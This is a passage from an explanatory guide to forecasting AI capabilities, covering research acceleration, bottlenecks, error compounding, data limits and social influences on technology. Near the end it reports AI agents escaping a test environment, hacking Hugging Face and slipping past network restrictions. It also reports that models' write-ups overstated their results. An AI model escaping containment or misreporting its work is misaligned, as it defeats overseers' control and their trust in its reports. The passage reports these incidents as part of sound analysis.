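In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12× a year because training compute grows 4× and algorithms improve 3×. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, or 144×. If training compute still grows only 4×, algorithms have to improve 36× a year, which in log terms is about 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

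Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a 2 to 3× speed-up requires 4 to 9× as much labor. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10×, which is like giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day.

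Anthropic's staff give a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the 10× very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated their gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4× to 2×. METR's staff, who knew about such overestimates, gave the lowest answers of any group.

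The amount of code written is a more objective measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship 8× as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a member of METR's staff, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI-written code could easily be longer or less useful, which would lower the estimate.

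The work left to people also limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth still takes a person as long as before, the job goes 10 times as fast. For a 12-fold speedup, people could do only about 8% of the original work at their old speed. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Repeating those ratings every few months would show whether the share left to people is shrinking to that level.

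### The case for higher spending

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. If Anthropic bought much more compute than that, its researchers may have sped up much less than the calculation suggests. According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

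This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments have a separate budget. A company can train its largest model on the usual schedule while running far more small tests of new ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how the credit would divide. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, close to Cotra's:

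rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company buys 2.5 times as much research compute to keep up with their ideas, progress runs 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, the researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive to make the same progress. In log terms, labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

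Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and this is the weak point of the argument. A company whose researchers had suddenly become more productive would want to give them more chips, but it would also want those chips to serve customers, and in a shortage it might not get enough for both. METR saw compute figures for many areas of Anthropic's research, but the public cannot use them to settle whether the researchers got the extra compute.

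Skeptics have made a cruder version of the argument. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions some who observed that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. That alone proves little, since capability has always risen more slowly than compute, roughly with its logarithm. Imas and Garicano's explanation holds only if spending has sped up as well.

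The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI caused most of the acceleration, next year's better models should push the pace above 2×. If extra compute caused much of it, the pace will fall back when research compute can no longer grow faster than the company's total chip supply. Until Anthropic publishes how much its research compute has grown, forecasters should give both explanations real weight.

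### How METR's estimate became a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's study appeared, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first used METR's 2× and 80% figures to isolate AI's part of the acceleration. They estimated that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one, which is close to 2 to the power 0.8. That put Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in their AI 2027 scenario.

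They then asked when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
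| Extend the extra research speed gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The full model simulates AI progress many times with different settings, and lets each improvement in AI speed up the next. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched their reading of METR's estimate and took the median date. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the median date moved later, because histories that meet both conditions usually grow more slowly.

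All the forecasters on the team now expect such a system in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

When several methods agree on a date, their agreement is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. These methods share much of their evidence, most of it from one company over one year. The productivity extrapolation also relies on the self-reports that METR distrusts, yet it still gives the latest date.

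The filtering also leaves no room for error in the 1.7× measurement. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an AI speed-up of 1.7× by November had less than a 4% chance. Others had similar expectations, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. When a measurement is that surprising and uncertain, part of the surprise is probably measurement error. If total progress were running at 1.3×, the bottom of METR's range, and AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI's part would be about 1.2×, within Greenblatt's forecast. A more cautious forecaster would keep many of the discarded histories but give them less weight, which would produce a later median and a longer tail.

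The surviving histories also assume that AI has strong research judgment. In the median history, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. METR's November tests of public models do not support this, since its researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Anthropic's internal models are stronger, but there is no comparable public test of them. Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

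### Where bottlenecks could stop the acceleration

Everything after 2026 depends on how well faster researchers can make up for limited compute. The formulas that Cotra and Tadepalli use let labor go on substituting for compute forever, with diminishing returns. Another formula treats them more like cooks and ovens, where extra cooks soon have nothing to cook on:

rate of progress = 1 / (0.55 / labor + 0.45 / research compute)

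Both inputs start at 1. With compute held there, the two kinds of formula give these results:

| Gain in research labor | Tadepalli's formula | Limited substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.0× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 2.2× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2× |

For a doubling of labor, the formulas give almost the same result. For a hundredfold gain, one predicts explosive progress and the other predicts almost nothing beyond what a tenfold gain already achieved. Data from before 2026 could hardly distinguish them, because AI helped only a little then. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in an Epoch AI essay that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

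METR's study could have helped test the limited formula in the table, which has a ceiling of 2.2×. The formula would be wrong if AI alone had made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast while research compute stayed on its old path. It could still be right if compute rose too, as Tadepalli supposes. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it said its view had changed several times as more information came in, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

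Good ideas could also be a bottleneck. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

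Epoch AI's test is a single problem, and the models worked on it alone. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, so the low scores and a large speed-up can both be true. People may still be supplying the ideas while AI carries them out quickly. In that case the pace could hold near its new level for some time, but it would keep rising only if AI got better at supplying ideas, the part that Epoch AI tested.

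Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance in late November to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). The AI Futures team gives 35% to 65% to a comparable milestone arriving a full year earlier. A published figure for the growth of Anthropic's research compute could narrow that gap within months by showing how much of the doubled pace came from added compute. So could a repeat of Epoch AI's test with a newly invented method that no model has seen.

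## Allowing for technical obstacles and a break in the trend

Extrapolation assumes that a trend will continue, so it cannot warn of a plateau or a breakthrough, as Sarma and colleagues point out. People who expect a plateau usually have a particular obstacle in mind, such as errors that pile up or training text that runs out. An obstacle can be real and still slow progress very little, because developers find another way. A forecaster can examine any such claim in four steps:

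1. State the mechanism, meaning what fails or becomes scarce and how that would hold back the capability in question.
2. Work out what the mechanism predicts that a continuing trend does not, and by what date.
3. Look for ways around it, especially ones that developers already use.
4. Estimate the probability that the obstacle takes effect before the deadline with no way around it, and how long the delay would be.

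Many claims fail at the second step because they don't include a date. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the claim that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back AI-assisted research. He thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out the strong version, in which compute would already have limited the gains, though this depends on how much of the doubling came from extra compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a limit later, but a forecaster can't use that version without an estimate of when.

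### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In talks in 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this makes long answers hopeless. If each token has the same small chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

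(1 − e)^n

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. Sarma and colleagues summarize his broader argument that large language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to errors the agent can't repair. If an agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of fatal errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises to 90%. Programming agents have good opportunities to repair errors because they can run the code, read the error message and try again. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model. The newer model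 was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but agents still struggled without clear feedback.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turned the idea into something forecasters could test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

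chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% time horizon)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% time horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is a quarter rather than a third, which is close given the noise in the data.

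In this model errors compound as LeCun described, but progress continues because halving the failure rate doubles every time horizon. Compounding errors therefore delay reliable work but do not prevent it. The 99% time horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is three and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, and two years if it takes four.

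In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. His essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A value below 1 means that the rate falls. Every model came out below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. The two versions give quite different success rates away from the 50% time horizon:

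| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% time horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the 99% time horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% one, and the delay for reliable work grows from six doublings to about ten. But Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better, and that curve gives a 99% time horizon 20 times as long. The data don't show which is right, so anyone who needs 99% reliability should measure it directly on short tasks instead of deriving it from a 50% figure.

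The failure rate may not fall during a task, either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling rate. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the failure rate is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks, whereas with a single constant rate its success would drop from 73% to 28%. The rate appears to fall only because nearly all the four-hour successes come from the easy group.

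Running each task twice helps test whether the failure rate falls over the course of a task. Succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long if the rate is constant, and at least as hard if the rate falls. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao found that succeeding twice was easier, which is evidence against a falling rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

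One explanation is that human time is only a loose guide to difficulty, and a model either can do a task or can't. This would fit Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs usually agree. Many failures would then come from missing abilities rather than compounding errors. Testing the same task at several lengths would help to check this explanation. Meanwhile, a forecast of the 50% time horizon needs almost no separate allowance for compounding errors, because the past data already include their effects.

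### A shortage of training text

Training data could run short because developers train models on more text every few years, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the public stock of such text and projected demand from current trends. The revised version forecast that training sets would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than the models' size called for.

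A forecast of when training text will run out can be fairly robust because demand grows exponentially. If training sets double every year, misjudging the stock of text by a factor of four moves the date by only two years. Running out of text would not necessarily stop progress, however. Villalobos and colleagues named three ways around the shortage: training on text that models generate, transferring skills from fields with plenty of data, and learning more from each example.

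In late 2024, many people thought the data shortage had arrived early. In a talk that December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end as people knew it because there is only one internet. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) proposed using the resources of huge numbers of edge devices, such as phones.

OpenAI has since published figures that partly support the pessimists. The figures show each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The company's gains over that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. From GPT-5.3 onward, pretraining improved again. Changes in how OpenAI splits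 text into tokens may partly explain this pattern, and the company says it had little unseen text to test on.

The flat stretch does not prove that text was scarce. GPT-4.5, a larger model from the same period, did better than GPT-4, so a larger model still helped when OpenAI paid for one.

Reasoning training got around the data shortage by using reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where the supply of data depends more on compute and new problems than on human writing. Forecasters could have seen this coming, because OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, before talk of AI hitting a wall peaked.

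Suppose a forecaster that autumn gave a 60% chance that gains from pretraining would stop for two years and, if they did, a 30% chance that developers would lack a good enough substitute. The probability of a stall in capability would then have been 18%. Someone who skipped the third step would have said 60%, mistaking the chance that pretraining gains would stop for the chance that capability would stall.

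### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that developers do not always overcome technical obstacles on schedule. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in the Phoenix area. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, eight years after Brin's deadline.

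A forecast with a much longer horizon also failed. In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because driverless cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Timothy B. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. National Review reported that the two bet on whether the cars would be widely available to people without licenses by her 16th birthday. Lee won in March 2026.

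Much of the delay came from rare situations. A demonstration drive can show that a car handles what happens on every trip, but it shows almost nothing about how the car handles a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips. The Miami Herald put Waymo's volume at 500,000 trips a week in May 2026, and at that rate such a situation comes up about five times a week. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists six recalls, over matters such as flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains and gates, and vehicles under tow.

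The sixth recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. The software failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May and resumed them over the summer. On November 11, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered another construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide.

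Waymo had aimed to give a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November it was still giving a little over half that. Average performance was not the problem, since by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The wording of the question also matters. Driverless taxis already work on city streets, but a bet described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* sets a harder standard. The programmer John Carmack bet $10,000 that cars able to drive under all conditions, except natural disasters and emergencies, will be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. A car that has to avoid freeways would not qualify.

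For AI agents, the length of the delay depends on how much harm a single failure does. A coding agent that fails one time in ten can still be useful if tests catch the failure and it can try again. An agent that sends payments cannot retry after a mistake, so a forecaster should expect a delay more like that of driverless cars.

### The multiplication trap

Skeptics sometimes combine several obstacles into one argument. Suppose someone says AI can automate AI research by a certain date only if six things go well: money, chips, power, training data, reliability on long tasks and research judgment. At 80% each, the chance that all six go well is 0.8^6, or 26%. That figure is correct only if the six are independent, all of them are necessary, and none has a substitute. Relaxing one condition at a time changes it a great deal:

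| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Independent, all needed, no substitutes | 26% |
| The steps share a cause: equal chances of a good world, where each has a 95% chance, and a bad one, where each has 65% | 41% |
| Each failed step has a substitute that works half the time | 53% |
| Any five of the six are enough | 66% |

The steps in this example break all three conditions to some degree. Funding pays for chips and power, so all three tend to succeed or fail together. Model-generated data can replace some human text, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

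Nate Silver, the election forecaster, made this mistake in August 2015. He described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump about a 2% chance, which is the result of multiplying six 50% chances together. But a candidate who clears the first three hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds of clearing the later ones should be higher.

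Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. If there are six possible ways around an obstacle, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 74%, but again only if they are independent. In either case, it helps to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps went as described, and to compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole.

### Combining a fast trend, a slow trend and a stall

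Once a forecaster has a probability for a stall, it can go into the forecast alongside the trends. Take the 50% time horizon one year from now. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, three scenarios might be:

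- Fast: the 3.6-month doubling time continues, and the time horizon reaches about 400 hours.
- Slow: growth returns to the seven-month doubling time of the record since 2019, and it reaches about 130 hours.
- Stall: it grows by only half a doubling, to 57 hours.

Each figure is a median. Let the standard deviation be 0.8 doublings for the two trends and 0.4 for the stall, and let the weights be 50% and 35% for the trends and 15% for the stall. The weight on a stall is low because METR found no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months. It isn't lower because Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in that conclusion.

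To combine the scenarios, the forecaster picks a number of hours, finds the chance that each scenario ends below it, and adds up those chances according to the weights. For 160 hours, or a month of work, the chances are 5%, 64% and nearly 100%:

0.50 × 5% + 0.35 × 64% + 0.15 × 100% ≈ 40%

That leaves a 60% chance of reaching a month. Repeating the calculation for other lengths gives the whole distribution. The table shows the results for several sets of weights, rounded to the nearest 5 hours. The last row adds a breakthrough, with a median of five doublings and a standard deviation of 0.8.

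| Weights | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend only | 200 | 405 | 820 |
| 50% fast, 35% slow, 15% stall | 55 | 215 | 645 |
| 35% fast, 35% slow, 30% stall | 50 | 140 | 555 |
| 40% fast, 35% slow, 15% stall, 10% breakthrough | 55 | 225 | 920 |

Replacing the fast trend alone with the first mixture roughly halves the median and cuts the 10th percentile by almost three quarters. Moving another 15 percentage points of probability from the fast trend to the stall lowers the median by a third but barely changes the 10th percentile, which was already inside the stall scenario. A 10% chance of a breakthrough hardly affects the median but raises the 90th percentile by more than 40%. Forecasters who argue about the median can therefore miss the scenario that matters most to someone preparing for an extreme outcome.

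The median of 215 hours falls between the slow and fast trends, and matches no scenario's central guess, because the forecaster doesn't know which trend will hold. The weights are also judgments, so they are worth publishing with the result, along with the events that would change them. For instance, two releases in a row with no measurable gain should move weight toward the stall scenario.

### Can current methods reach work that takes judgment?

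These weights apply to tasks with checkable answers. The case for a stall is stronger for work that reinforcement learning cannot easily reward, such as METR's judgment tasks, on which models did poorly. OpenAI's agents also still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and work they present as finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. LeCun's broader objection implies that more training of the same kind will not fix these weaknesses.

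However, results on real research assignments are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. Agents also did not always do better on work that is easier to check. They succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. Memos may be held to a looser standard than working code, which would explain part of the difference. Scores also rose quickly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though those games have a checkable goal.

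The evidence so far fits a lag better than a permanent limit. But the OpenAI figures cover only assignments that researchers had already chosen, so they are weak evidence about whether agents can decide which work is worth doing. For research that depends heavily on judgment, a 30% weight on a stall is a more sensible starting point than 15%, but it should apply to a measure of that research rather than to the time horizon. At the end of 2027, METR could test the skeptics' claim by again asking models to design tests of AI systems. If time horizons have doubled three more times by then and METR's staff still find none of the designs useful, a forecaster should raise the weight on a stall well above 30%.

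## How culture, law and expectations change what gets built

A trend in AI capabilities can also change because people decide to change it. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately made its new model worse at hacking. Neither company had run out of data, chips or ideas. How much forecasters should allow for such choices depends on whether people control the direction of technology at all, which has long been disputed.

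### Does technology follow its own path?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Allan Dafoe, who wrote a thesis on the subject and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained the debate over it in an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025. The best evidence for determinism is the regularity of long trends. Thousands of engineers with different aims contributed to Moore's law, yet the number of transistors on a chip was predictable years ahead. Some inventions also depend on earlier ones. For example, it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power.

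Later historians and sociologists studied individual technologies in detail and found that people had disagreed over what to build. Their approach is called the social construction of technology. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses the bicycle as its example. Most riders of high-wheeled bicycles were young men with money and nerve who rode for sport. Custom kept women on tricycles, though an 1885 magazine columnist conceded that a woman might be excused for cycling to church if she had no other way there. Pinch and Bijker distinguish these groups because each saw different faults in the machine, and a fault became a problem to solve only if some group cared about it.

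The air-filled tire was first meant to reduce vibration, which bothered people on low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers didn't mind vibration, the public thought the fat tires looked ridiculous, and most engineers considered them a monstrosity. Then a racing bicycle with air tires outpaced every rival on the track, and soon no serious racer would use anything else. Cyclists and the public accepted the tire because it solved a different problem, how to go fast. Someone forecasting its success from the demand for comfort would have predicted failure. Pinch and Bijker add that speed on a track wasn't the natural test of a bicycle, since most people rode on ordinary roads.

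The two views are easier to reconcile than their supporters thought. Dafoe argues that close study of individual decisions explains a design well but is a poor way to explain a trend that lasts for decades. Physical limits rule out many options, and people choose among the rest. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. About a century passed before suitable electronics made his ideas practical. Earlier choices also narrow later ones. For example, once a city has spread out to suit cars, its residents have trouble going back to walking.

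A strict determinist would extend a capability curve regardless of the news, while a strict constructivist would first ask who is sustaining the trend and whether they still want to. On the middle view, how much those people's choices matter depends on how broad the measure is. One company's decision usually has little effect on the trend of a broad measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a hacking score for the best downloadable model can depend on it.

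### When a trend becomes a target

Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, made his prediction about transistors in 1965, partly because he thought it would sell more chips, according to Hooker. The Semiconductor Industry Association later used the prediction, known as Moore's law, as a baseline for its roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their research years ahead, according to Sarma and colleagues. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not follow it.

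This is an example of reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. Reflexivity also changes how a forecaster should set a range. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the setback from a bad year is permanent. An industry that has committed to a target may instead spend more after a bad year to catch up, in which case errors build up more slowly. But the whole industry may give up the target at once when meeting it becomes too expensive.

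### Chips, tests and money

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network, the technology behind today's AI. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train one, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But training consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and ordinary processors spent too much time moving those numbers in and out of memory. Graphics chips made for video games were much better at this multiplication. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

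The hardware lottery may still be going on. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chips too, by writing software for hardware that is not yet widely available, which creates a market for it.

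Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Existing chips therefore largely determine which ideas developers can use on a large scale over the next year or so, but not over the next five years. In a five-year forecast, a rival method's poor results today may only mean that it has no suitable chips. A shortage of chips can also influence what researchers work on. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that being unable to simply add compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

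Benchmarks influence AI research much as races influenced the bicycle, because developers work on what raises scores on popular tests and may tune a model to a test directly. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that was optimized for conversational style and differed substantially from the publicly available model. Some of the methods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest use Arena ratings as a measure of general ability, and a forecaster who used this rating that way would have started from an inaccurate estimate. Progress on a benchmark that developers compete on is also a poor guide to abilities that nobody tests.

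A change of opinion can end funding. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to the country's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that its methods worked on toy problems but failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few universities. The slow progress that followed is weak evidence that Lighthill was right, since the cuts helped to cause it. In the United States, Thinking Machines, which made an unusual parallel computer in the 1980s, went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the military research agency.

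A similar loss of confidence today would come mainly from investors. It would affect next year's models less than those of 2029, because companies commit to data centers one to two years ahead.

If companies keep their best models secret, public scores can flatten even when progress hasn't slowed. Two releases in a row with no measurable gain are evidence of a technical stall only if the companies are still releasing their best models.

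### Forecasts that could prevent what they predict

Moore's law increased effort, but the forecasts that followed METR's study of Anthropic could reduce it. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and is "scared, sad, and angry" about it. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Six months is unusually soon, even among people who worry about such risks.

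If a forecast's warnings lead lawmakers or company boards to slow AI development, the forecast may turn out wrong because people believed it. The same warnings could also lead a rival company or government to speed up. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, so forecasters have no basis for a standard correction. They can instead publish one forecast that assumes no response, another that assumes a response, and the probability of a response.

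A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown needs to define what would count as one. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If 2027 ends without such a researcher, people will argue over whether some pause was substantial enough to excuse the miss, unless the forecasters have already said how long a pause must last and how many companies must join for it to count.

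### Two decisions from 2026

While developing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into both its training text and its reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed the material from both but kept general coding practice, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The released model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

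Because the two versions are otherwise similar, the difference between them is a fairly direct measure of the decision's effect. The score fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate. The model's predecessor had scored only 33%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Measured in log-odds, Moonshot gave up about a quarter of the gain over that predecessor. Hacking draws on general coding skill, which may be why removing the hacking material did not reduce the ability more.

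Moonshot said it did not want its downloadable models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, so the company may also have been thinking about the law. Such decisions can change the relationship between two scores, so a forecaster who used older models to predict K3.1 Pro's hacking score from its coding score would probably have guessed too high.

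OpenAI's training pauses affected capabilities in general. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

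On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The pause ended on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

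If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an eleven-day delay is a tenth of a doubling and would lower a year-end forecast by about 7%, much less than the forecast's ordinary uncertainty. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. The abandoned model and the runs on hold probably delayed OpenAI more than the pause itself, but OpenAI has not published how much time they took.

### From a capability to a public release

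To forecast what the public will be able to use, a forecaster can multiply two probabilities:

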